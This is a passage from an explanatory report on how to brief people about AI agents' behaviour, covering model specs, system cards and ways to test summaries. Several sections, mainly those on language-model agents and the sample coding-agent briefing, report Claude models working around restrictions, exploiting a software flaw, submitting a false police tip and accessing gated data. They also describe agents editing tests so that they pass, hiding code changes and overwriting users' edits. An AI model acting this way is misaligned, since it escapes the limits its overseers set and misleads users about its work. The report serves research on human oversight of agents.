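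Much of this gain may have come from the robot learning what its partner wanted. Nikolaidis and Shah note that swapping roles also gives the person a chance to adapt, but their comparison does not separate the two effects. With an agent whose policy is fixed, only the person can learn. Having the operator play the robot's part for a few minutes, with only the robot's map and sensors, might still be worthwhile. She would find out what it can't see, which is hard to learn from watching it.

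### Changing the agent between rounds

After some practice, a person may want to change the agent's behaviour rather than keep working around it. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) let people do this in the game Overcooked. The agent's policy was a decision tree with only two or three outcomes, and between rounds people could add conditions, change actions and adjust probabilities.

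The 50 participants, in five groups of ten, played four rounds in each of two kitchens. One group could edit the tree. A second could only look at it, and a third worked with the same agent but never saw the tree. For a fourth group, the agent retrained itself for five minutes after each round, and participants then saw its new tree. The last group worked with a neural network that had trained with a variety of partners.

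In one kitchen, the cooks could earn more by passing ingredients to each other and making mixed soups. There, people who edited the tree scored significantly higher than people who only looked at it, and they improved over the four rounds. In the other kitchen, a barrier forced the cooks to pass everything across it, and editing brought no significant advantage.

People who saw the tree did not score measurably higher in either kitchen than people who did not. This is discouraging for anyone writing a strategy summary, because the tree described the agent's policy completely and accurately, and people saw it before working with the agent again. But with ten people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The agent was also weak, so people may not have been able to do much with what they learned.

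In the kitchen with the barrier, the neural network did better than every version of the tree agent. In the other kitchen, it did significantly better than every version except the one people could edit. So letting people edit an agent helped, but starting with a more capable one helped at least as much.

Editing also takes skill. Participants gave the editor an average usability score of 58 out of 100, though scores varied greatly between people. Those who knew decision trees improved more in the kitchen with mixed soups. When one person edits an agent that a whole team uses, the others don't know what has changed, so their summary needs updating just as it would after a new release.

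### Dividing the information

Designers rarely have to choose just one of these methods. The medic might learn different things about the supply robot at different times:

| What she needs to know | When to tell or show her | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy loads go south | Before the first round | The rule rarely changes, and she needs it in every round. |
| What the robot's lights mean | Before the first round | She can't use a signal that she doesn't understand. |
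| How much room the robot needs to turn | In practice | It is easier to judge by standing next to the robot than from a number. |
| What the robot looks like when it is stuck | Beforehand, and in a staged practice round | It is rare, so she might not see it for weeks. |
| Which branch of a fork it is about to enter | During the work, before she has to choose | It depends on the situation at that moment. |

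The second row is easy to forget. In the Minecraft experiment, participants watched a 30-second video about what would appear on screen before they built with the robot, and had to answer questions about reading a decision tree before using that display. A briefing can also include guidance on how far to rely on a signal. For Fernandes and Sardinha's agent, it might read, "Messages show what the agent currently plans to do. Its plans change often, so watch where it goes." This wouldn't make the agent easier to work with, but people might feel less let down.

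### Should the agent adapt instead?

Much of the research on Overcooked aims to train agents to fit in with people, rather than making people study the agents. According to Fernandes and Sardinha, Carroll and colleagues showed in 2019 that agents trained only with other AI agents do very badly with people, and improved them by using recordings of human play in training. Later researchers did without the recordings. In fictitious co-play, an agent trains with a population of artificial partners of varying skill, so that it learns to cope with many kinds of behaviour. The neural network in the editing experiment and the cooperative agent in Wang and colleagues' study both trained this way.

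Agents can also adapt during the work. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) tested an agent designed to adjust to unfamiliar partners, using data from 119 people. The agent achieved significantly higher team scores than two other agents, and participants found it more trustworthy and easier to work with than one of them. This is stronger evidence of better teamwork than anything yet published on strategy summaries.

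Still, people need information even when an agent adapts to them. Wang and colleagues' cooperative agent did significantly better with people than the self-trained one, but predictions raised scores with both. A person working with a cooperative agent still benefits from knowing whether it will go left or right.

Agents also adapt well only to behaviour similar to what they were trained with. Paleja and colleagues tested one of Carroll and colleagues' agents in a kitchen where it is efficient to pass ingredients across the central counter. When the human player put an ingredient on the counter, the agent froze for about 80% of the remaining time, and the team scored nothing. When the player gave up on this plan and each cook fetched ingredients separately, the team scored 40. A player who had read "it doesn't take things you leave on the counter" could have skipped the first attempt.

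Training with many partners can teach an agent to avoid cooperating. About a third of the partners in fictitious co-play act at random, so Paleja and colleagues suspect the agent learns to do everything itself. In the kitchen with mixed soups, two simple programs that shared ingredients scored 408, compared with 306 for two that worked separately. Agents trained by fictitious co-play scored about the same as the programs that worked separately, and teams of one such agent and a person did not score much higher.

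Giving an agent a model of its partner does not always help either. *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) tested a language-model agent in a real-time shared task, with and without the ability to reason about what its human partner was thinking. The study found no significant difference in the team's best score, regardless of how the person and the agent could communicate.

If both partners adapt, they can also get in each other's way. Suppose the medic and the supply robot meet in the north corridor. If each goes south next time to avoid the other, they will meet again there. One of them has to be predictable, or they have to agree on who gives way. If the robot always gives way, the summary the medic gets can be very short, but she still needs to read it, or she may keep trying to avoid the robot.

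An agent can adapt and still be easy to describe. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, had a language model write an Overcooked agent as a readable program in two parts. One part predicts what the partner will do next, and the other uses that prediction to choose the agent's action. The system then tests the program with an artificial partner, and the language model identifies which rule caused problems and rewrites it. After ten rounds, the program runs without the language model.

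Twenty volunteers, nearly all new to the game, played with the resulting agents. The full version predicts what the person will do and acts on that prediction. For example, when a soup is ready and the agent predicts that the person will serve it, the agent starts on the next pot instead of also fetching a dish. This version had the highest average score in all five kitchens, ahead of versions that ignored the prediction or made none.

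The program did less well with unfamiliar artificial partners in a kitchen where the cooks have to pass things across a counter. Zhang and colleagues explain that it can pick up its training partner's habits, such as when to leave an onion on the counter, and a new partner's habits may differ. A person could adopt the program's habits if she knew them, and here they are written as rules. Under one rule in an early version, the program predicts that a partner holding an onion will put it in a pot, unless the partner's recent actions suggest otherwise. A summary could turn this into advice: "If you pick up an onion, the agent will predict that you'll put it in a pot." Zhang and colleagues did not test whether people play better after reading such rules.

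## Describing agents built on language models

Zhang and colleagues' Overcooked agent stops using the language model once its rules are finished, so a designer can copy those rules into a briefing. Most agents that people work with today use a language model at every step. A coding agent, for example, has no written policy to copy. It reads some files, chooses a command, sees the result and chooses the next one, sometimes for hours.

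### What a language model changes

HIGHLIGHTS and similar methods rank situations by the agent's Q-values, and a language model has none. It assigns a probability to each possible next token (a short piece of text), and an action consists of many tokens. These probabilities don't measure how much the choice of action matters. A model can assign its next command a probability close to 1 whether that command lists the files in a folder or deletes them.

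Entropy, which Huang and colleagues used to find critical states, is not much better. A language model can write the same action in many ways, so entropy can be high, suggesting uncertainty about what to do, even when the likely outputs are three differently worded commands that delete the same folder.

A designer could estimate the stakes by experiment. She could take 40 moments from recorded runs, try three actions at each, and let the agent finish the task ten times after each action. That makes 1,200 runs, or 200 hours of agent time at ten minutes a run. Someone would also have to score the results, and an open-ended task such as "tidy up this code" has no obvious score.

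It takes less work to search the recordings for actions that are hard to undo or that affect other people, such as deleting, sending, paying and publishing. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly advises models to prefer reversible actions, keep their actions in proportion to the goal and avoid bad surprises. The search also accounts for the person's interests, which the Q-value methods left out at the fork where a medic was waiting.

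An agent's behaviour depends on its standing instructions, tools and permissions as well as its model version. If c is this configuration, the probability of action a in state s is π(a | s, c). A team with three models, four instruction files and two permission settings has 24 configurations, too many to summarise separately. The team can test a few very different ones, describe what they have in common and list the exceptions. An update can make what users know about the agent's failures out of date, so the summary also needs a version number and a date.

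### Which earlier methods still work

Sampling an agent's runs still works, but each task needs several runs because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose a developer gives a coding agent a task that requires a software package it has no permission to install. In 14 of 20 runs it stops and tells her, and in six it copies the package from another project. With so few runs, the true share of workarounds could plausibly be from 12% to 54%. Rare behaviour is as easy to miss as it was with robots.

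Text summaries carry over well to agents built on language models. SySLLM needed hand-written rules to turn observations into words, whereas a coding agent's transcript is already mostly text. Descriptions of failure groups carry over too, as long as users can recognise the groups. Comparing two versions of an agent is harder than it was for Frogger agents, because two runs of the same version also differ. The designer has to compare how often each version does something, rather than what each did in a single run.

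Methods that infer a small set of reward weights from an agent's choices are less useful for agents built on language models. The delivery robot's reward depended on mud and distance, but nobody has such a short list of factors for an agent that writes software. Video is also a poor format for most of these agents, though a few lines from a transcript can replace a clip.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). One scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

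Even a careful search can miss things if it doesn't cover every relevant transcript. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts found only three of the four because it missed a set in which Claude had internet access.

A small team can use the same two steps. To learn how its coding agent reacts to being blocked, a team with 2,000 recorded runs can search them for "permission denied" and read only the runs that contain that phrase.

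### What developers want their models to do

Before recording anything, a user can read what the developer has published. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that leading developers around the world have begun to publish documents on how they intend their models to behave. There is still little independent guidance on writing these documents.

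The best-known example is OpenAI's Model Spec. It centres on a chain of command, which determines whose instructions the model should follow when they conflict. Some rules are fixed, while others are defaults that developers or users can change. A user can change the model's tone with a hint, but she has to ask explicitly for it to depart from the facts. This tells a collaborator which of the model's behaviours she can change, and how.

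The chain of command can also explain behaviour that looks arbitrary. Suppose the company that makes a coding tool has told the agent never to edit files outside the current project. A user asks for a change to a shared library, and the agent refuses. Under the Spec, the company's instruction takes priority over the user's. But if she can't see that instruction, she may conclude that the agent can't edit libraries.

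In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A model should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and transparent, respect human agency, and show care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

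Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old one and found several details that would affect someone working with an agent. Under a new note, a model should not get around a prohibition by delegating the action or taking an indirect route. A model should also treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation, unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise. However, users can now override the general guidance on controlling side effects.

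The new version also has more guidance on using earlier conversations and stored memories to interpret a request. This may make the agent more helpful, but it may also make a shared briefing less reliable, because two colleagues with different histories could give the same instruction and get different results.

Anthropic's equivalent of the Spec is its constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. A user can look up a rule, but to predict behaviour from a description of character, she has to imagine what someone with that character would do. People already tend to reason about AI systems this way, and they are often wrong.

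The Spec also contains a small number of short examples of good and bad responses. OpenAI usually chooses hard requests near an important boundary, much as a designer would choose clips for a summary. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the October version is that many new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. A clip of a robot avoiding a burning corridor would be uninformative for the same reason.

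### Why the intention is not a prediction

OpenAI usually writes the Spec to be up to three months ahead of its models' present behaviour, and doesn't present it as an accurate description of them. When OpenAI published the October version, it acknowledged that its models did not yet fully meet it, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026).

OpenAI gives several reasons for the gap. Training can lag behind a change in the Spec or accidentally teach something that conflicts with it, and training can't cover every situation. A model may also learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons, and then behave unexpectedly in new situations. This last problem matters most to a collaborator, because nobody has tested the model on the collaborator's own project.

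OpenAI publishes Model Spec Evals, a set of tests that checks as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. A good result shows that a model usually follows a rule in those examples, but not how often it will follow the rule over a long coding task with a user's own tools and permissions.

The Spec also covers only the model, while the user works with a product that may include memory, monitoring and other layers. Still, the Spec helps her tell a fault from a deliberate choice. If an agent gets around a prohibition, OpenAI did not intend it, and it may be worth reporting. If the agent warns her about her decision and then carries it out anyway, it is behaving as OpenAI intends.

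### What developers have seen their models do

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, contain more evidence of how models actually behave. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), for two models from that year, covers safety tests, attempts to cheat on tasks, and the use of computers and coding tools. These documents mainly help people judge whether a model is safe to release, so a collaborator has to search them for the few facts that affect her work.

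The figures can also be hard to apply. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online digest of the card for Claude Mythos Preview (an earlier 2026 model), gives two very different kinds. In coding tests that supplied the beginning of the model's output, the model behaved destructively 18–25% of the time, compared with 40–48% for Claude Opus 4.6. In Anthropic's automated monitoring, it got around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model).

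The test figures are useful for comparing models but are a poor guide to an ordinary day's work. Even the low rate found in monitoring can matter, because an agent may produce hundreds of completions in one run. At a rate of 0.01%, with 200 completions per run and independent events, about 2% of runs would include a workaround. A developer who started 50 such runs would have a 63% chance of encountering at least one. The true rate was below 0.01%, and workarounds probably cluster in runs where something blocks the agent. Knowing what happens after a block would therefore help her more than knowing the average rate.

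In the card for Claude Fable 5, an average obscured a different problem. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had limited the model's effectiveness on certain requests about developing advanced language models, without telling users when it did so. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. If people doing such work sent 1% of all requests, about 3% of their requests would have been affected. They couldn't have told a deliberately weakened answer from the model's best attempt. After criticism, Anthropic told Fortune that flagged requests would visibly fall back to another model. A notice when this happens helps these users more than a paragraph in a long document.

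### Working around a restriction instead of stopping

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes how Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and accessed data that required a token it lacked or a fee it had not paid. Claude also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged that the known cases had minimal real-world impact.

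Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence". According to the report, as quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given. This description already has the condition and action that a good summary sentence needs, and a user can adjust how she works based on it. She should tell the agent to stop and report if something blocks it, and check what it did after any block. If the consequences would be serious, she should remove the agent's access rather than rely on an instruction.

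Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it filled in a Philadelphia police form with a false tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The failure looks more like a gap in the list of prohibitions than like persistence. A list of permitted actions would have been safer, such as one that let the agent read any page but required it to ask before sending anything.

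Users can't tell from the report how often to expect such behaviour, because it doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. The cases also come from Anthropic's tests and internal use, where the configuration may differ from a customer's. In the more serious incidents that Anthropic reported in September, the models lacked the safeguards of the released versions. Their instructions also described a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

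Anthropic is now changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, so the warning may become outdated. Keeping it until someone has tested a newer version does little harm, because a user loses almost nothing by asking an agent to stop when it is blocked.

A 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog names specific failures, such as altering records and hiding a code change, so that other researchers can measure them. A reviewer who reads that an agent "sometimes hides a code change" knows to compare the agent's report with the list of files it changed.

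### Published documents and a collaborator's decisions

The table compares these documents with the decisions that a developer makes when working with a coding agent.

| Decision | What published documents offer | What she still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the work | Test results for coding and computer use | Whether the agent is better than she is on her own project |
| Timing her actions | Very little, since it depends on the task and the product | How long it works before there is something to review |
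| Keeping out of the way | General guidance on side effects | What happens if she edits a file it is working on |
| Handing over | How the model should interpret unclear or conflicting instructions | What it assumes in practice when she leaves something out |
| Checking results | Examples of known failures | How often they occur on her kind of task |
| Stepping in | A stated aim that the model should accept correction and shutdown | What a stuck agent looks like, and what state her files are in after she stops it |

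Developers can't fill in the last column for every customer, and many publish little even about the agent itself. The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, surveyed the public documentation of 30 agents and found that most developers share little about safety and evaluations. Someone in the user's organisation will usually have to fill in what's missing by watching the agent work.

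### Summarising a model from its answers

A language model can help with this by writing a summary of another model. In *Report Cards* (2024), Yang, Cui and colleagues had one model read another's answers on a particular subject, a few at a time, and build up a written description of the other model's strengths and weaknesses. They tested whether a reader could use the descriptions to tell two models apart, and whether ratings based on the descriptions agreed with ratings based on the answers.

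The first test is similar to the one in the SySLLM study, where people matched a summary to a video. Both are limited because one distinctive habit can be enough for a match even if the rest of the description is useless. The second test is better at detecting false praise, but it still concerns how good a model is, not what it will do next. The models from 2024 are obsolete, but the method could work with any model whose answers someone has recorded.

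Later work has focused more on finding weak areas. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the questions in a test into a tree of skills, from broad to narrow, and picks out the branches where a model does badly. These branches are named groups of failures, so they could go directly into a briefing if a user can recognise them. But an agent's failures often depend on what happened earlier in the run, such as whether something blocked it, and a tree of separate test questions doesn't record that.

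### Asking the model about itself

It would be much easier to ask the agent how it behaves. A good test of its answer is whether it helps someone predict what the agent does. Chen, Zhong and colleagues applied this test in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). If a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it doesn't, the explanation has misled the reader. The models they tested often gave explanations that failed in this way, and the more plausible explanations were no more accurate.

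Models have some usable information about themselves. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to predict their own answers to hypothetical questions. The models did this better than other models trained on the same record of their behaviour, but only on simple tasks. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues found that models trained to make risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking, although nothing in their training data described them that way.

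These experiments used older models, and newer ones may predict their own behavior better. But self-prediction worked on simple questions, and a collaborator needs to know how an agent behaves on long tasks with tools, which are very different. An agent that says it always stops when blocked may only be repeating what its developer intends, so its answer is not a guarantee. A designer can treat the answer as a draft claim and count how often it holds in recorded runs, as she would with a sentence from SySLLM.

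### Plans shown before a run

Many agents can show the user a plan and wait for her approval before they start. A plan covers only one run, so it isn't a strategy summary, but it can include things a general briefing can't, such as which files the agent is about to change.

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) built a tool called *Cocoa*, in which researchers and an agent edit a plan together and decide who will do each step. In a laboratory study with 16 researchers, participants found the agent easier to steer with Cocoa than through an ordinary chat, and no harder to use. Without these assignments, a user has to guess how the work will be divided.

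A larger experiment was less encouraging about people's ability to judge plans. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks with different levels of risk, such as booking a flight. The agent could work well when the plan was good and people helped carry it out where necessary, but they easily trusted wrong plans that looked plausible.

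A preview is worth reading only if the user spots enough of the agent's wrong assumptions. Suppose a plan takes two minutes to read, one plan in ten contains a wrong assumption, and each wrong assumption takes 40 minutes to fix later. If the user reads none of the plans, she spends an average of four minutes per plan on fixes. Spotting half the wrong assumptions saves her two minutes per plan, which only makes up for the reading time. Spotting 80% saves her 3.2 minutes, or 1.2 after subtracting the reading time. A summary of the agent's usual wrong assumptions might help her spot more of them, though neither study tested one.

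A plan also can't cover problems the agent doesn't foresee. If the agent doesn't know that a website will charge a fee, it can't list the workaround it will try. A user could read and approve an accurate plan and still be surprised by the kind of behaviour described in Anthropic's October report. She needs to know beforehand how the agent reacts when a plan fails, and to ask it to get her approval before it changes the plan.

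### Showing people the agent's instructions

Another possibility is to show the user the developer's instructions to the agent. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) studied how people react when they find out about such instructions. For a month, 22 adults chatted with Day, a companion chatbot that the researchers had built, without knowing that it had a goal for each conversation. In total, they talked to it for about 75 hours over roughly 192 sessions.

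In interviews afterwards, the researchers gradually showed participants the profiles Day had built of them, its conversational strategies and its instructions. Under one kind of strategy, Day kept asking about the same subject, which made some participants feel pushed. Under another, it changed the subject, and people felt it was deliberately taking over. One participant came to think that "it has a mind of its own".

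Learning about the instructions made some people feel more in control but left others disenchanted, as if they had seen a puppet's strings. Yun and colleagues therefore recommend showing this information only to people who ask for it.

The participants saw the instructions only after the month was over, so the study doesn't show whether knowing them from the start would have improved their conversations. Disenchantment is also a bigger loss with a companion than with a coding agent, whose user probably wants to see what controls it. For her, raw instructions are a practical problem because they may be long and the agent may not follow all of them. A briefing could instead include only the few instructions that affect her decisions, with a note on how reliably the agent follows each one.

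### A sample briefing for a coding agent

The following one-page briefing is an example with an imaginary agent and made-up figures. It is for a programmer joining a team that already uses the agent on its billing software. The team recorded the agent's runs, staged situations that rarely come up, and counted the outcomes.

**Working with the coding agent on the billing project (illustration)**

This summary applies to version 4.1 with our standard instruction file. The agent can edit files and run tests, but it can't access the internet or install packages. We tested it in November 2026.

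The agent is a good choice for repetitive changes across many files and for first drafts of tests, which it does faster than we do. Tax and rounding rules are better done by hand, because many of them aren't written down in the code. The agent got 9 of 24 such tasks wrong.

| When this happens | The agent usually does this | What you should do |
|---|---|---|
| You don't say which folders it may change | It edits any file that seems relevant (38 of 40 runs). | Name the folders in your request. |
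| It starts a task | It reads for three to six minutes before its first edit. | Read its plan during that time and correct it then. |
| You edit a file it is working on | It overwrites your changes (5 of 6 runs). | Work on a separate copy of the code. |
| A test keeps failing | It sometimes changes the test instead of fixing the code (7 of 31 runs). | Look at changed tests first when you review. |
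| It lacks a permission | It sometimes finds a way round (6 of 20 runs). | Add "If something blocks you, stop and tell me." With that line, it stopped in 19 of 20 runs. |
| It is stuck | It repeats a command and gives no warning. | Press Stop after the third repeat. Its edits stay in the files, so undo them yourself. |

The tool makes the agent ask for permission before deleting a file or sending code to the shared project, but the agent doesn't ask before changing the database settings.

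The developer intended the agent to tell you when it is unsure of an answer. We haven't tested whether it does, so you can't assume that silence means it is sure.

*Not covered:* anything involving real customer data. We have never let it near any, so ask Priya before you do.

This summary goes out of date when the version, the instruction file or the permissions change. Until someone repeats the tests, collaborators can rely only on the advice about naming folders, working on a separate copy and reviewing changed tests, which is safe to follow whatever the agent does.

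## Testing whether a summary helps

To find out whether the coding-agent briefing works, a team could ask new programmers if it was clear, quiz them on the agent's habits, or count how many of their edits the agent overwrites. The count is closest to what the team wants to improve, but collecting it takes weeks of real work. Researchers face the same trade-off, and many don't test their explanations on people. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents, only 16 of which included a user study.

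### From liking a summary to working better

The table lists six possible measures, starting with the one furthest from real collaboration.

| Measure | What people do in the test | What a good result can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Liking the summary | Rate it, or choose between two | They may have learned nothing. |
| Feeling that they understand | Rate their own understanding or confidence | They may be wrong. |
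| Choosing the better agent | Pick the agent they would want to act for them | They may not know what either agent will do next. |
| Predicting actions | Say what the agent will do in situations the summary left out | The predictions may not affect any decision they make. |
| Deciding when to take over | Choose the moments to step in | They may do no better than the agent once they have control. |
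| Team performance | Do the task with the agent | The score may have improved for some other reason. |

In their 2019 paper, Amir and colleagues proposed seven measures. Five of them concern the user's knowledge and work:

- how well she predicts the agent's actions in new situations
- whether she can say what its goals are and which outcomes it values
- whether she can tell which of several agents will do better, and spot an agent's blind spots
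- how confident she is, and whether her confidence goes with accuracy
- how well she and the agent perform in a simulated joint task after she has seen the summary

The other two are the computing needed to produce the summary and the mental effort of reviewing it. Amir and colleagues point out that a summary may improve prediction but take more effort to use, which a single measure would not show.

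### Standard instruments

Researchers already have tests for situation awareness, workload and how smoothly a team works together. The best-tested one for situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which the experimenter freezes the task at unpredictable moments, asks questions and compares the answers with the facts. The rescue robot's operator might have to say where the robot is, why it has stopped and which way it will go next. These questions match the three levels of situation awareness, and a summary should mainly improve the answers to the last two.

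*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies. SAGAT detected the expected difference in 85.5% of 152 studies. The figure rose to 94% in the 64 studies that froze the task during the trial, analysed the answers by level or by question, and had enough participants. An alternative that asks questions without stopping the task detected the expected difference only 64% of the time. It also lets people postpone a question until they are less busy, which may inflate their scores. All these percentages assume that the expected differences were real.

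Asking people to rate their own situation awareness is easier but much less reliable. Most studies found no significant correlation between the most common self-rating and the answers to freeze questions. The ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload. People who have just done well also tend to rate their awareness higher, so an operator whose mission succeeded by luck may report that she knew what was going on throughout.

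Reviews differ on whether freezing a task disturbs it. A cautious experimenter can ask the questions in separate rounds that don't count toward the team's score. The method would also suit a coding agent. The experimenter could pause the agent halfway through a task and ask the programmer which files it has changed and what it will do about a failing test.

The usual workload questionnaire is NASA's Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart developed in the 1980s. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, and the total score is a weighted average of these ratings. If two groups of operators rescue the same number of victims but one reports a lower workload, that group probably has more attention left for other jobs.

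Fluency is how smoothly the partners' actions fit together. Hoffman published a scale in 2019 on which people rate how much they agree with eight statements, such as "the human-robot team worked fluently together". Hoffman also described four measures of timing: how long the person waits, how long the robot waits, how much of the time both are active, and the delay between the end of one partner's action and the start of the other's.

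The statements are a weak measure by themselves. HRI Scale Database's *Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) gives the scale a quality rating of 46%, because its development met only 6 of 13 guidelines. In *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions*, Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues (2023) had about 50 people rate each of five sets of three videos in which a person and a robot worked with different timing. In 33 of the 40 comparisons (eight statements for each of five sets), the evidence was against any effect of timing. The clearest exception was that people thought the team worked more fluently when both partners were active together for longer and idle together for less time.

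These people were watching a team, and someone who has to wait for a robot may notice delays more. But waiting times are easy to record, so an experimenter can check whether people waited less without relying on ratings.

Another useful measure is the number of conflicts between partners. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, suggest recording how often partners block each other, attempt the same part of the job or misunderstand each other. For the medic, this would mean counting meetings in a corridor, and for the programmer, overwritten edits. A summary is meant to prevent these conflicts, so the counts may show an effect before the overall score does.

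### Why a result may not carry over

People's confidence that they understand an agent is a poor sign that they do. Towers and colleagues trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, one each to eat dots, hunt ghosts, survive, and lose a life as fast as possible. One hundred people saw explanations of an agent's behaviour and tried to identify its goal, which they had a 25% chance of guessing at random. They also rated how well each kind of explanation had helped them understand the goal.

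| Explanation | Correct answers | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from the agent's training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Rewards the agent expects over its next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| The agent's next action, in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Highlighting of what influenced the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the agent almost as well from a description of its next action as from the video, but their accuracy with the description was close to chance. When they were "very confident" after reading it, they were right only 21% of the time. The expected rewards ranked second in accuracy but last in the ratings, so a designer who chose by ratings would have kept the description and dropped the rewards.

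Ratings can also miss a real benefit, as they mostly did for the new team summaries in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*.

Even with objective tests, how much a summary seems to help can depend on the test. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) compared a new way of choosing clips with random selection. When people had to recognise how the agent would behave in a new setting, they were right 36% of the time with the new clips and 4% with random ones. When they had to predict whether the agent would succeed, the scores were 69% and 63%. The first test had 10 people per group and the second about 20, so all four figures are rough. The second test is more relevant to someone who needs to know when the agent will fail.

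The best-known evidence against proxy tasks comes from *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020). Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, and for each one a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was wrong about six. For half the photographs, its explanation was four pictures of similar meals, and for the other half it was a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised.

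In the proxy task, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, other people judged the meals themselves with advice from the AI, and 65 of them saw explanations.

| | Pictures of similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: predicted the AI correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: preferred this explanation | 62% | 38% |
| Real task: preferred this explanation | 37% | 63% |
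| Real task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The proxy task results didn't suggest that pictures would help people catch the AI's errors. In the real task, people caught more errors with the pictures, but most preferred the other explanation. Buçinca and colleagues think this is because a prediction task forces people to study the explanations, while people making a decision can skip them and follow the AI's advice. When 11 other people did the real task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the pictures, as in the proxy task. Having to talk may have made them study the explanations too.

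The two explanations differed significantly only when the AI was wrong. Since it was right three times in four, overall accuracy works out at about 74% with pictures and 73% with lists. This matches the proxy task's result that the two were about equally good overall, so the experiment doesn't show that prediction tests are useless. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results, but no other group appears to have done so.

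Later work supports the general warning. *Explain To Decide*, a 2023 review, found that explanations improved the joint performance of people and AI in some experiments, but in others made no difference compared with showing the AI's answer alone. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), which used 20 prediction questions as its main measure, accepts that such scores do not necessarily translate to team performance. It argues that they are still a minimum requirement, because an explanation that can't help people predict an AI in a controlled setting is unlikely to help them elsewhere.

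That is a good reason to run a cheap prediction test before an expensive trial, unless the summary gives direct advice. Such a summary may fail the test and still be useful. For example, advice to "work on a separate copy of the code" can save a programmer's edits even if she can't predict what the agent will do to them.

The meal experiment also kept the explanations in view, so it could not measure forgetting. A quiz given right after a briefing, when the operator has no other work to do, will probably overstate what the operator can use on a mission.

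### A sound trial, step by step

The following design tests a summary for the medic and the supply robot. It would also work for a coding agent if the tasks and counts were changed.

1. **Fix the plan.** Choose one main result, such as deliveries per session, and the smallest gain that would justify making the summary. Decide now who counts as a novice. In the Minecraft experiment, the researchers drew that line after seeing the data.
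2. **Measure people alone.** Have everyone do some deliveries without the robot. Sort them into novices and experts, then assign people at random to the three groups within each category.
3. **Give each group its material.** All three learn the task and the controls. One gets nothing more, one reads the summary, and one reads a plausible text of the same length that contains nothing useful, such as "The robot plans its route carefully and adapts to conditions."
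4. **Record the reading time.** Give every group the same total time, so that people with nothing to read can start work at once.
5. **Have them work with the robot.** Include situations that the summary describes and others that it doesn't. Record deliveries, waiting, meetings in the corridor and takeovers, and give people the workload questionnaire at the end.
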